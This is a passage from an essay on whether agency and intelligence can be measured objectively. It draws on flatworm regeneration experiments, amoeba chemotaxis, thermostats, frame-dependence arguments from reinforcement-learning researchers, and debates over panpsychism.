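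*The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, on Levin's side of the debate, argues that flatworms are unlikely to have a built-in response to barium, since they would rarely have encountered it in their evolution, and that finding the right genes is therefore an impressive feat of problem-solving. The point about barium is fair, but worms may well have inherited a general response to cells whose salts are out of balance. Such a response could adjust the right genes without searching through combinations.

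### Only as good as the baseline

Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge this weakness. They write that *K* is "only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search used for comparison, and that a handicapped blind search makes a system look too intelligent. In their example of a small circuit in the brain's cortex, the random walk could be through the strengths of its connections, the firing rates of its neurons or whole sequences of spikes. Each choice would change the number of possible states by orders of magnitude, which would add a constant to *K* or subtract one from it. In their view, the virtue of *K* is that it forces researchers to state such choices openly.

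They also say that the blind walk must be in exactly the same problem space as the system's own search, but their calculations don't closely follow this rule. In the amoeba's problem space, the states are about 500 patches on the surface of the cell and the operators are the bulges it pushes out, but the blind walk moves across the dish. The flatworm's states are the densities of its cells and the voltages along its body, but the blind walk moves through sets of genes. The five-part description therefore does little to determine the baseline in either case.

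The baseline cancels out when researchers compare two systems in the same problem space. A cell that arrives in 300 seconds scores 0.3 more than a cell that arrives in 600, however long blind search would have taken. But the arrival times alone give the same ranking, and the comparison doesn't show that either cell is intelligent.

A silica bead with a radius of 1 micrometre in a glass of water can serve as a control, though this is an illustration and not a published experiment. The bead sinks at about 2.2 micrometres per second and covers 100 micrometres in about 46 seconds. Without gravity, collisions with water molecules would move it at random, and the formula used for the amoeba gives a blind time of about 46,000 seconds. The bead's *K* is 3, higher than the amoeba's. A bead with twice the radius sinks four times as fast and diffuses half as fast, so its *K* is 3.9.

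Proteins pose the same problem for the flatworm's score. A protein is a long chain that must fold into a particular shape. As *Protein Structure Prediction* recounts, Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that a chain trying every possible shape would need longer than the age of the universe, yet real proteins fold within seconds or milliseconds. Their *K* is therefore more than 17, and more than 20 for the fastest. Levinthal proposed that neighbouring parts of the chain form stable bonds early, which greatly narrows the remaining possibilities, as the clicks of the lock do for the burglar.

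The flatworm's genes might also give partial feedback, with each of the ten changes helping a little by itself. The stem cells could then test all 2,700 single changes in one round, keep the best one and pass it on. They would have all ten changes after ten rounds, again in about 12 days. Experimenters could find out whether single changes help, and the answer would shift *K* by more than 20.

### Gravity in the baseline

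Defenders can reply that gravity belongs in the baseline. A blind bead in a glass of water would also sink, so the real bead does no better and its *K* is zero. That is surely the right result, but it doesn't follow from the definitions. The constraints list only impossible moves, and gravity doesn't make any move impossible, since a collision can still knock the bead upward. Gravity could enter through the costs, with upward moves costing more, but then the bead's advantage would grow, because a random walk goes up half the time and the sinking bead hardly ever does. Defenders would have to add a rule that the blind walk drifts with whatever forces act on the system.

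They can also reply that intelligence requires getting round new obstacles, which Chis-Ciure and Levin include in their definition. If we put a small cup under the bead, the bead settles in it and stays there. Amoebas do much better. *Understanding the Cell's Response to Chemical Signals* (Muljadi, Fu and Cheng, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers switched the attractant to the other side of a channel, and the cells reorganised themselves and set off in the new direction after about three minutes. In another, cells at a fork tended to take the branch with the attractant, although its resistance to flow was a hundred times higher. Cochet-Escartin and colleagues mention that some cells find their way through mazes by using up the attractant around them, which creates a gradient they can follow.

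This is good evidence that the amoeba has a kind of flexibility the bead lacks. But the amoeba's *K* doesn't include this evidence, because it describes a trip across open ground. A stream also gets round a new boulder, so a test with obstacles still needs gravity in the baseline.

Obstacles can be built into an efficiency score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test for AI systems, counts the moves a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment and compares that number with the moves needed by people who are also new to it. The human comparison removes the need to invent a blind search, but it makes human performance the standard, which Chis-Ciure and Levin set out to avoid. The test also can't be used on organisms such as flatworms.

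### What counts as the system's own policy

Anyone who includes gravity in the baseline has to explain why the amoeba's sensing is left out. The calculation treats the two alike, since it removes whatever gives the movement its direction and computes how long the trip would take without it. Calling gravity external and sensing internal doesn't justify the difference, because the bead's sinking also depends on its own density, and the cell's direction also depends on a chemical gradient outside it.

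A better reason is that gravity pulls the bead down, whereas the attractant doesn't pull the cell. It binds to receptors on the cell's surface, and the cell burns its own fuel to crawl. Experimenters can separate the sensing from the crawling. Levine and Rappel show cells that a drug has left round and motionless. A signalling molecule still gathers on the side of each cell that faces a pipette leaking attractant, and the pattern changes when somebody moves the pipette. The cell also amplifies the signal, making the difference between its front and back several times greater than the difference in the chemical outside. The bead has no separate response that an experimenter could block or redirect without changing its weight.

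That difference is real and justifies treating the sensing as the cell's policy. But it also applies to a thermostat and to the sensor on Adams's garage door, so it won't persuade Adams that the amoeba thinks. A stricter sceptic could put the receptors and the signalling network into the baseline as well, on the grounds that they are chemistry. Chis-Ciure and Levin themselves remark that at the level of a system's parts, everything looks like "just physics". The blind amoeba used as the baseline would then have working receptors and head straight for the attractant, so the real amoeba's *K* would be zero. The best evidence against this sceptic comes from the experiments with moved pipettes and forked channels, and it doesn't depend on calculating *K*.

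## Whether agency depends on how the system is described

Under the formula for *K*, a sceptic can reduce the amoeba's score to zero by moving its receptors into the baseline. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that no measure of agency can avoid such choices. Most of them work at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. They say agency must be measured relative to a frame, a set of commitments made before the measuring starts.

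In "Agency Is Frame-Dependent", Abel and colleagues derive four properties of agency from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions and later work by Moreno. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to that goal. For each property, they look for a choice that the system itself doesn't settle.

### Four choices about one thermostat

Suppose an old-fashioned thermostat is set to 65 degrees. If an observer counts only the device on the wall as the system, its input is the air temperature, its output is a signal to the furnace, and its goal concerns something outside it. If the observer also includes the furnace and the room, the input is the weather, and the system resembles a body that keeps itself warm. Abel and colleagues borrow a similar example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person's stick can count as part of the person or as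 part of the surroundings.

They admit that this choice may look different in kind from the others, because it only specifies which system we are talking about. It does look different. A person with a stick weighs more than the same person without one, and nobody concludes that weight depends on the describer. The device and the heated room are two systems, so they can differ in agency without conflict.

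An observer needs a list of causal variables to decide whether a system is the source of its actions. If the list includes the position of the thermostat's contact, the furnace starts because of something inside the device. An observer who records only the weather, the dial and the furnace will attribute the same heat to a cold night and a tenant who likes 65 degrees. Kenton and colleagues accept that their own test for agents depends on which variables the model includes. But leaving the contact off the list doesn't mean it has no effect. Cutting its wire stops the furnace whether or not anyone recorded the contact. A harder case is MacDermott and colleagues' mouse, which counts as an agent in one causal model but not in an equivalent one.

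Goals are the most difficult part of the problem. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees Celsius fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Observers therefore need a further principle, such as usefulness or simplicity, to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and they have to supply that principle themselves.

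Experiments can help us choose between descriptions of a system's goal. A thermostat's goal might be to keep the room at 65 degrees, to keep the air beside its metal strip at 65 degrees, or to keep the strip at a certain angle. If someone puts a lamp next to the device, the strip warms up, the furnace stays off and the room gets cold, which counts against the first goal. If someone clamps the strip in its "off" position, the furnace stays off even when the air beside the strip gets cold, which counts against the second. The third goal remains, but no experiment can settle whether keeping a piece of metal at an angle is a meaningful goal.

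The last choice is what counts as adaptation. The thermostat responds differently to cold and warm air, so in one sense it adapts. But it always responds the same way to the same temperature, so an observer who counts only changes in the rule itself will find no adaptation. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. That is true, but observers who define adaptation differently can still agree that the thermostat's output varies with temperature and that its rule doesn't change with experience.

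Abel and colleagues conclude that since an agent needs all of these properties, agency depends on the frame too. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they have shown only that several frames are plausible. Some may still be better than others, and they themselves ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They offer no mathematical definition of a frame and describe their argument as purely philosophical. Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), for example, cites the argument in passing as part of a growing literature on AI agency.

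### Chairs and photosynthesis

Searle had distinguished more sharply between what belongs to a system and what observers bring to it. Leaves carry out photosynthesis and hearts pump blood whether or not anybody describes them that way, so he calls these features intrinsic. A rock in the woods may be shaped like a chair, but he calls its being a chair observer-relative, because it functions as one only for somebody who uses it or regards it that way.

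Searle thinks that whether something is a computation depends on an observer, just as whether something is a chair does. A person doing long division consciously follows the rules, and this explains how they get the answer. A computer only behaves as if it were following them, and its voltages count as zeros and ones because people treat them that way. He compares asking how the visual system computes an object's distance to asking how a nail computes how far to travel into a board.

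Searle's remarks on thermostats suggest that a thermostat's agency is only partly observer-relative. He says that people define thermostats and carburettors by their physical effects, which is why nobody claims to be able to make a carburettor out of pigeons. On this view, holding a room near 65 degrees is as intrinsic to a thermostat as pumping blood is to a heart, but the tenant supplies the standard by which 65 degrees is a success and 60 a failure. The thermostat would then itself regulate the temperature, but toward somebody else's goal, which is close to what threshold theorists say.

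"Intrinsic" can also mean either definable in physical terms or real, and a feature can be real without being definable in physical terms. Nobody can define money by its physics, for example, but a man who believes he has a thousand pounds in the bank can be wrong. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) disputes Searle's arguments that a computer's symbols are less than fully objective. Searle grants that some physical systems are much better suited to computation than others.

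### Two computations in one material

Bongard and Levin (2023), in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, accept that computation depends on the observer and think biologists should welcome this. Their main evidence is polycomputing, their term for a single piece of material carrying out several computations at once, with different observers able to read different results. Bongard has shown that a material with only 30 parts can compute two logical functions, AND and XOR, at the same time. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and XOR gives 1 only if exactly one of them is. The inputs are vibrations, and the two answers appear at different frequencies. When both inputs are 1, a device tuned to the AND frequency therefore reads 1, while a device tuned to the XOR frequency reads 0.

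Bongard and Levin find similar overlaps throughout biology. A spider's web, for example, both catches prey and picks up sounds. In their account, an observer doesn't have to be a person, because cells and organs can also exploit what their neighbours are doing. They advise biologists to stop asking what a system is really computing, and they apply the usefulness criterion to computers as well. They cite relativity's frames of reference as a precedent.

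The experiment supports a more modest conclusion: the two readings are compatible, and an observer can't find every computation in every system. Anyone with a full recording of the vibrations can extract both readings. But Bongard's group used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, to find an arrangement of grains that would perform both computations. The search would have been pointless if every heap of grains already performed any computation an observer chose.

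Steering toward a goal also requires more than producing an output that somebody can read. A furnace warms the room, and the gas company can estimate how cold the night is from the number of minutes the furnace runs each hour. The thermostat responds when the temperature drops, but it does nothing to correct the company's estimate if that is wrong. Many observers can therefore get information from the same furnace without the furnace pursuing a separate goal for each.

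### A demand of reason

Desmond and Huneman argue in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency* that the observer's contribution comes from reason itself, so no individual chooses it. They define an agent as a system that has a purpose, achieves it as fully as it can when its environment changes, and is itself a cause of achieving it. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl does not meet the last condition.

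Desmond and Huneman separate two questions that writers on agency usually treat as one: whether agency belongs to the basic contents of the world, as mass does, and whether biologists could explain organisms without it. Some biologists answer no to the first and yes to the second, and use talk of goals as shorthand for natural selection. Followers of Aristotle answer yes to the first and no to the second, and add purposes to nature. Desmond and Huneman follow Immanuel Kant in holding that agency is not among the basic contents of the world, but that no finite reasoner can understand organisms without it.

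Kant's example is a regular hexagon drawn in the sand. The laws of nature permit countless shapes there and favour none, so anyone who finds the hexagon will assume that somebody had the idea of it. The parts of an eye likewise obey their own laws, and a slight change to one part would destroy sight. Kant argues that we can make sense of such an unlikely arrangement only by thinking of the parts as organised for seeing. Desmond and Huneman add that any finite reasoner, even one as powerful as the largest supercomputer, would have to do the same. They therefore deny that seeing agency in organisms is an optional projection or a shortcut for slow thinkers.

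The hexagon is a risky example, because a thin layer of heated fluid often settles into hexagonal cells, and physicists can explain them without supposing that anyone had the idea of a hexagon. A better theory may later explain something that now seems inexplicable without a purpose. Desmond and Huneman are also more cautious in presenting their evidence about biology than in their conclusion. They point out that attempts to do without agency have failed so far, but they decline to say whether natural selection could eventually replace it. Their best case is an organism that behaves adaptively in conditions its ancestors never met. If selection shaped its behaviour for the old conditions, success in the new ones looks like luck. A selectionist can reply that selection favoured flexibility, so the conditions were not new in the way that matters.

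Even if they are right about reason, their view explains little about what in organisms makes them agents. They claim that we can't avoid describing a bacterium as seeking sugar, not that the bacterium has a purpose in the way it has a mass. But we use the same faculty of reason when we look at a marble, and we can describe the marble without mentioning purposes, so the difference has to come from the bacterium and the marble.

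### The comparison with velocity

Dependence on a frame doesn't make a quantity subjective. A woman who walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train going 30 metres per second has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Nobody thinks that either figure is a matter of opinion, and there are two reasons for this. A rule connects the frames:

*v*<sub>ground</sub> = *v*<sub>train</sub> + 30

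Some quantities are also the same in every frame. If one passenger walks down the train at 1 metre per second towards another who is sitting still, observers on the train and on the ground agree that the gap between them is changing by 1 metre per second. Near the speed of light, there is still a rule for converting speeds between frames, though it is more complicated, and all observers agree on the speed of light.

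Abel and colleagues describe frames for agency but give no rules for moving between them. Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019), which they cite, supplies part of what is missing. Jiang considers a program that learns to play a video game from shrunken images of the screen. The shrinking can count as part of the program or as part of the game. Jiang shows that this choice can change the best possible policy but not the average score of any fixed policy, since anyone can run the policy and add up the points.

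The same thing happens if our thermostat has a plastic cover that slows the warming of its strip. Say it keeps the room within a degree of 65 for 80 per cent of the day, and switching the furnace at random would manage 40 per cent. If the cover is part of the device, fresh air reaches the boundary, and the best policy might manage 90 per cent. If the cover is part of the surroundings, only delayed information gets through, and the best policy might manage 80. Let the grade be the share of the possible improvement over random switching that the device achieves:

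Cover inside: (80 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.8

Cover outside: (80 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 1

The grade depends on the frame, but anyone who knows both limits can convert one grade into the other, and the room is equally warm in both frames. In these respects, the grade is like velocity. However, the quantity that stays fixed across frames is how well the thermostat achieves a given goal, and this is true only while the observers agree on the goal.

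In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) study when a group of agents behaves as one agent, and provide rules for moving between detailed and simple descriptions. A simple model is faithful to a detailed one if changing the parts and then simplifying gives the same answer as simplifying and then making the corresponding change.

They tried this on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who voted on how much to pollute. After changing the citizens' preferences, they predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with predicting no change, this cut the error by 95 per cent under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting scheme and by 89 per cent when the median vote won. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it increased the error by 9 per cent. The observers and their method were the same each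 time, so the way its citizens voted made a country a better or worse candidate for agency.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that describing a system differently can't always make it an agent. They call an agent non-trivial if its policy changes when the rules governing other things change. Roughly, if each part of a system follows a fixed rule, the system is at most a trivial agent in any faithful simple model that keeps every distinction among its inputs.

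The thermostat can seem to adapt when an observer's distinctions are too coarse. Its strip follows a fixed rule, starting the furnace below about 65 degrees. Suppose an observer records only whether the room is below 70. In a mild week, the temperature is usually 68 when the observer records "below 70", so the furnace stays off, while in a cold week it is usually 55, so the furnace runs. The device seems to have changed its policy to suit the weather, but the apparent change disappears once the observer records the actual temperatures. The theorem explains how the coarse frame produces this appearance.

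This is progress, but it concerns whether something is an agent by one definition. Nobody has a rule for converting a degree of agency in one frame into a degree in another. A change of frame can even change which of two systems ranks higher. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a rock that stays put outscores a mouse that usually goes to its cheese, provided the observer treats moving as an option for the rock. Adding the rule "always stay" to the baseline puts the mouse ahead. In physics, by contrast, changing frames never reverses which of two passengers is walking faster relative to the train.

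### Grounds for preferring a frame

If there are no general rules for moving between frames, it would help to have reasons for choosing one. Following Dennett, Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be the criterion. This could be circular, because an observer who picks whichever frame makes the goal model look best will give the rock the option of moving, and so a high score. It would be fairer to first pick the frame in which people can predict the system best by any method, and then check whether a goal model predicts it best in that frame.

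Causes can also give a reason to prefer one description over another. The rock fails Kenton and colleagues' causal test, which is a reason not to describe it as having the option of moving. The same test favours drawing the boundary around the thermostat and its designers together. Desmond and Huneman argue that an explanation can look causal or not depending on how finely someone describes the behaviour and the purpose, which is a difficulty for any appeal to causes. A finer description is plainly better than one that records the thermostat only as above or below 70, but there may not always be a better description.

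Self-maintenance supplies a boundary more directly, since a cell builds its own membrane. *A Matter of Time* (2026) adds that the structures that keep an organism going act, decay and regenerate over different periods, so a claim about agency has to specify a timescale. A protein may last for hours and a bone for years, but neither needs maintenance over a single second. The theory ranks systems by the dependencies their organisation contains. This gives a partial order, in which some pairs of systems may have no ranking, and it fits agency better than a single scale from least to most would.

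Self-maintenance gives no preferred boundary for a thermostat, because warming the room doesn't rebuild the thermostat's bimetallic strip. A threshold theorist will say this is because the thermostat isn't an agent, while a continuum theorist will say that self-maintenance is the wrong guide for machines. The causal test and the self-maintenance test can therefore lead to different frames for the same device, and choosing between them raises the question of what agency is again.

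### Relative to a frame or up to the observer

Paris is east of London and west of Berlin. "Is Paris in the east?" has no answer until someone picks a reference point, but after that the answer depends only on where Paris is relative to that point. If agency is relative to a frame in this way, the observer chooses the frame, but facts about the system determine whether it is an agent in that frame.

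Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, defend a stronger view, that agency emerges from social interactions and can't be located or measured in an individual. They think its status can change with the observer or the legal setting. Some kinds of agency do work like this. A company can sign a contract because the law allows it to, and a change in the law could end that. Timaite and Castelle warn that AI companies may gain from persuading the public that their models are agents, since blame can then shift from the company to the model. This warning has more force if there are also facts about what the models can do, because without such facts the public could hardly be mistaken about the models.

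Abel and colleagues' argument supports only the weaker view. An observer can choose whether to study the device or the whole heated room, and whether to count a fixed response as adaptation, but can't choose what the furnace does when somebody puts a lamp beside the strip. Agency may also depend on what the observer is able to change, which is a separate source of relativity. The missing conversion rules are still a practical problem. Unlike observers who report different velocities from a train and from the ground, two biologists who report different degrees of agency for the same tissue in different frames often can't work out whether they disagree.

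## Whether agency changes when the observer's tools change

Two biologists could agree on a flatworm's boundary, variables and possible goals, and still give it different degrees of agency because only one of them has a drug that changes what the worm regrows. The difference comes from the observer's toolkit, meaning the interventions available and the resources each one requires. The toolkit affects how well an observer can control the worm much more than how well they can predict what it will do.

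Levin accepts this kind of relativity. His measure of efficiency divides prediction and control by the observer's effort and knowledge, so he calls the results "observer-dependent (not absolute)". He also writes that estimates of intelligence "say as much about the observer and their limitations" as about the system.

Chis-Ciure and Levin add that looking for intelligence in an unfamiliar system is "an IQ test for the observer". They are replying to evidence that some reports of learning in single cells don't replicate. A failed experiment may mean that the cell can't learn, or that the experimenter hasn't found how to teach it. Levin predicts that experimenters will be able to train tissues to build particular structures by using nutrients as rewards and shocks as punishments. If a tissue didn't learn, he could reasonably ask whether the experimenter had used the wrong reward.

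But an observer can also fail such a test by seeing intelligence where there is none. The correct answers to an IQ test don't depend on who takes it. If it is a mistake to overlook a system's intelligence, the system must have been intelligent before anyone noticed. This is hard to reconcile with Chis-Ciure and Levin's statement, in the same article, that assessments of cognition are observer-relative and not "unique ground truth".

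### How to grow a second head

A planarian's trunk, the part between its head and tail, normally regrows one head and one tail, and surgery alone doesn't change this. *A Novel Biological Activity of Praziquantel Requiring Voltage-Operated Ca2+ Channel β Subunits* reports no regrowth errors in more than 1,000 *Dugesia japonica* trunks.

In *Long-range neural and gap junction protein-mediated cues control polarity during planarian regeneration*, Oviedo and colleagues (2010) blocked signals that travel through nerves and through gap junctions, the channels connecting neighbouring cells. Planarian worms grew extra heads with new brains, and did so again when cut later without further treatment.

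In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues measured how often this happens. They kept trunks for up to three days in half a litre of spring water mixed with ten microlitres of octanol, which blocks gap junctions. Of nearly 600 trunks, 25 per cent grew two heads, 72 per cent looked normal, and the rest had no eyes. Octanol washes out of the tissue in about a day, but when the researchers later cut 100 of the two-headed worms in plain water, all of them grew two heads again.

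The worms that looked normal had changed too. The researchers cut 155 of them in plain water, some as late as eight weeks after the first operation, and 23 per cent grew two heads. Another dose of octanol made little difference: 24.5 per cent of 439 worms grew two heads. Octanol seems to leave these worms with about a one-in-four chance of growing two heads after each cut. If that chance stays the same, about 24 per cent would still have one head after five more cuts.

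The change is reversible. The drug SCH-28080, which increases the voltage across the worm's cell membranes, turned 34 per cent of 102 two-headed worms back into one-headed ones. The restored worms kept regrowing a single head through at least four more rounds of cutting.

In *The Role of Early Bioelectric Signals*, Durant, Bischof and colleagues (2019) reduced the voltage in injured worm tissue during the first three hours after cutting. They used ionophores, chemicals that carry charged particles across membranes. Gene activity had changed by the sixth hour, and worms grew two heads even though the ionophores had washed out.

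New instruments can also improve prediction. In the 2017 experiment, the normal-looking worms had ordinary tails according to every genetic marker the researchers tried, and their stem cells were in the usual places. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed a headlike electrical pattern near the tails of the worms that later grew two heads.

### An invented cost table

Suppose an experimenter wants a two-headed worm. One method is to build the second head directly, by grafting it on or by steering each cell into place. The other is to change the worm's target and let the worm grow the head. If both methods produce the same worm, we can compare them by cost alone. Let *C*<sub>parts</sub> be the cost of building the head directly and *C*<sub>target</sub> the cost of changing the target. The advantage of the goal model is

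(1 / *C*<sub>target</sub>) / (1 / *C*<sub>parts</sub>) = *C*<sub>parts</sub> / *C*<sub>target</sub>

A score above 1 means that changing the target takes less time. The times in this table are invented, but the one for octanol uses the real success rate of one in four, so at 15 minutes per trunk, producing a two-headed worm takes an hour on average.

| Toolkit | Building the head directly | Changing the target | Score |
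|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery only | 10 hours | Not possible | 0 |
| Surgery and octanol | 10 hours | 1 hour | 10 |
| Surgery, octanol and a future device that cheaply steers every cell | 0.1 hours | 1 hour | 0.1 |

The score rises and then falls, while the worm stays the same. Even one small fact can change the score. Durant and colleagues report that all the fragments Oviedo's group took from just in front of the tail grew two heads. An experimenter who learned this would need only 15 minutes per worm, and the score for octanol would rise from 10 to 40.

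The zero for surgery applies only to the number of heads. Someone with just a scalpel can turn one worm into several by cutting it up and letting each piece regrow what is missing. The goal model is already very useful for that task.

### Present tools or unlimited tools

If a worm's degree of agency depends on the tools people have now, then flatworms everywhere became more agentic when a researcher first tried the right drug, and they would become less agentic if everyone forgot the method. This is very hard to believe, because agency is supposed to be a capacity of the worm.

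If agency depends on the best tools anyone could ever have, it seems to disappear. Someone who could steer every cell without effort would never need to know the worm's target. The same goes for a pigeon if an engineer can control its neurons one by one, which Levin says "may someday be possible", and eventually for people. Dennett's Martians, who predict people from the motions of particles, raise a similar problem for prediction. Dennett can reply that the Martians miss a real pattern, but someone with full control of the cells or neurons could miss it too and still get any result they wanted.

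One answer is that the drug revealed a disposition the worm already had, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Salt is soluble even if it never touches water, and it was soluble before there were any chemists. Likewise, a brief chemical signal could always have made a flatworm grow two heads, whether or not anybody knew.

There is good evidence that planarians already had the ability to grow two heads. Praziquantel, a drug used against parasitic worms, also produces two-headed planarians. According to *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, so does ivermectin, which opens chloride channels, if the water's chloride level is such that opening them reduces the voltage across cell membranes. Durant and colleagues mentioned in 2017 that very thin fragments sometimes grow two heads without any drug. *Bipolarity in planarians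 is not induced by space travel* recounts that Jenkins found four two-headed worms in a single untreated culture.

This answer explains the discovery of the drug well. The surgery-only score was too low because the experimenters didn't know what the worm could do. But the worm could also be controlled by a device that steers its cells, and this was true before anyone built one. If every possible tool counts, then that device always counted, and the goal model never had an advantage.

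Chemists avoid this problem by naming the solvent when they report solubility. About 36 grams of table salt dissolve in 100 grams of water at room temperature, but hardly any dissolves in cooking oil. Chemists don't define salt's solubility by the best possible solvent. Similarly, anyone reporting a system's degree of agency would need to name the observer's tools.

### Scores as relations

Once we name the toolkit, the score is a relation between the worm and that toolkit, so every row of the table can be true at once. If the table's figures were real, the score of 10 for octanol would have been correct even before anyone tried octanol on a worm. The discovery only changed which row applied to the experimenters. Similarly, a woman objectively becomes an aunt when her sister has a baby, although nothing about her has changed.

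This is the most natural way to read Levin's statement that estimates of agency depend on the observer, and it fits Chis-Ciure and Levin's view that ascribing cognition is a claim about tools. We can still learn something about the system from such a score, because octanol doesn't make a brick grow a head. With the same toolkit, any difference in score between a worm and a brick must come from the worm and the brick.

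However, Levin's ratio includes both effort and knowledge, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other. The octanol recipe took years of research to find but takes a minute to read, and it isn't clear which of these times a second laboratory should count.

Rankings can also change with the toolkit. A biologist who has octanol but no dog treats might find it easier to change a flatworm's target than to get a dog to sit. We could say the dog has more agency because it scores higher with most toolkits, but somebody would have to decide which toolkits to include.

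A more serious problem is that these relations don't explain what the worm does. The trunk grows a second head the same way whether the experimenter spent an hour or a week on it. If agency is supposed to help explain the growth, it can't consist in how much time the experimenter saved.

### Why a small signal is enough

A short bath in octanol must work because of something about the worm, since octanol contains no plan for an eye or a brain. Physics Today's *Bioelectric signaling controls tissue shape and structure* makes this point about tadpoles that regrew amputated legs after a change in voltage at the wound. The cells could already make the new legs' muscles, working nerves and toenails, and the change in voltage contained no information about any of these.

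This suggests that agency depends on the structure that makes a small signal sufficient. A drug that works is evidence of this structure, but the structure exists whether or not anyone has the drug. Levin sometimes writes as if he agrees, saying that crediting a system with agency often helps an observer because it picks out the system's "true features".

The structural answer also makes the future device less of a threat. Suppose that building a second head directly means sending commands to 100,000 cells, while changing the target means sending commands to 100 cells at the wound. These numbers are invented too. If each command costs *c*, the score is

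100,000*c* / 100*c* = 1,000

The score stays at 1,000 however little effort each command takes, as long as the experimenter uses the device both to build directly and to change the target. It fell to 0.1 in the table only because the device reduced the effort of building directly while the experimenter still used octanol to change the target. Anyone who could steer every cell with the device could also use it to change the voltages at the wound. If commands took no effort, the ratio would be 0/0, which is undefined.

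But counting the commands a system saves us isn't enough to identify agency. One spark can set off a barrel of gunpowder, which saves lighting each grain separately, so gunpowder would score very high. It isn't an agent, though, because it doesn't correct for disturbances on the way to a particular result, and we can't give it a different target by using a different spark.

The flatworm does better on both counts. Its pieces rebuild a whole body from many starting points and then stop. Levin reports that changing the worm's electrical signals can produce no head, one head, two heads, or a head shaped like that of another species. A switch with two positions could not produce all these outcomes, although one with several positions might still be a good goal-free model.

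The octanol results fit Levin's comparison with a thermostat less well. A thermostat set to 65 degrees reliably brings the room to that temperature, but octanol gives a worm only a one-in-four chance of growing two heads. In most worms, octanol seems to make the target unstable instead of setting a new one. The two-headed worms fit the comparison better because they keep their new form every time.

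I'd rather a theory of agency explained the worm than the price of controlling it, and the structural answer does this best.

It does, however, require changing the usefulness criterion so that easy control through a goal is evidence of agency instead of what agency consists in. Continuum theorists can accept this, since the relevant structure may come in degrees. The change also brings them closer to threshold theorists, who have always wanted agency to depend on how a system works.

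### A surgeon and a teacher

Observers with the same tools can still have different aims. Suppose a woman needs a new hip and is also learning Italian. Her surgeon has to treat the joint as a mechanical part, because no explanation or reward will repair it. Her teacher explains her mistakes and chooses exercises that interest her. Their approaches differ because their aims differ, and the best way to do each job would stay the same even if they had each other's training and equipment.

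The difference between the surgeon and the teacher threatens objectivity less than a difference in tools would, because they are asking about different outcomes. The surgeon also needs a goal model when asking for the patient's consent or telling her not to eat before the operation.

Combining these results into one grade for the whole person is much harder. An average would depend on how many operations and lessons we counted, and a hospital and a school might choose very different numbers. An engineer designing a lift needs to know only her weight, but lowering her grade for that would be absurd. Using only her best result would avoid this problem, but then a thermostat that is easy to reset might score as high as a person who can pursue thousands of goals. A list of the outcomes a system can steer, and how well it steers each, would be more informative.

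The best method sometimes changes even when the aim stays the same. Levin gives the example of someone who wants a healthier metabolism and so locks the refrigerator at night and hides the keys where their midnight self will be too lazy to look. Thinking about long-term health is enough to change this person's behavior during the day, but a locked door works better at midnight. The aim and the available tools are the same at both times, so the difference must come from the person, who has less patience at midnight.

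## Whether the continuum leads to panpsychism

Critics since Searle have objected that continuum accounts slide into panpsychism, because even particles would have a little agency and so a little mind. The slide is easiest to examine as a numbered argument:

1. Agency has no lower bound. Simpler systems have less of it, but nothing has none.
2. Particles have minimal goals, because they follow paths of least action. (Action is a quantity that physicists calculate for an object's whole path from one place to another.)
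3. Consciousness accompanies the pursuit of goals.
4. So there is some consciousness everywhere.

Premises 2 and 3 alone imply that particles are conscious. Premise 1 makes premise 2 easier to believe, because a scale with no zero must assign particles a positive value.

### How much of the argument Levin accepts

In his 2022 paper on TAME, Levin accepts something close to all three premises, though he calls his remarks on consciousness provisional. He thinks even particles have a minimal degree of goal-directedness, and concludes there may be "no true '0'" on the scale of consciousness. He doesn't spell out the physics, but cites several works, including Richard Feynman's 1942 thesis on the principle of least action in quantum mechanics.

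He then limits the conclusion by saying that TAME, unlike "other panpsychist views", doesn't treat mind as "baked in" regardless of a thing's structure. How conscious something can be depends on its causal organisation. Piling particles together doesn't amplify their tiny goals, so a rock is no more conscious than its particles and probably less. Living things are organised in a way that does amplify those goals.

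The word "other" suggests that Levin counts TAME as a kind of panpsychism, and even with these limits, his view is similar to other kinds. Many panpsychists also deny that rocks are conscious. They think a rock's particles have some very simple experience, but that a heap of them needn't have an experience of its own.

Levin could better avoid panpsychism by holding to his own account of goals. He says that consciousness accompanies "specific types of cognitive processes", and his paper opens with the claim that no indivisible being is cognitive, because all known minds have parts. When he explains how a composite agent pursues a goal, he lists mechanisms for measuring the present state, storing a target state and reducing the difference between them. An electron has no parts, as far as physicists can tell, so it has none of these mechanisms. On this account, Levin would have no reason to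 attribute a goal to it.

He says that biologists can test his hypotheses about bioelectricity without accepting that minds are everywhere. He also doubts that anyone can say anything definitive about consciousness from the outside.

### Goals, minds and experience

Panpsychism is easy to confuse with two weaker views. One is that every living thing has a mind but rocks and electrons don't. The other is that all matter has goals but very little of it experiences anything.

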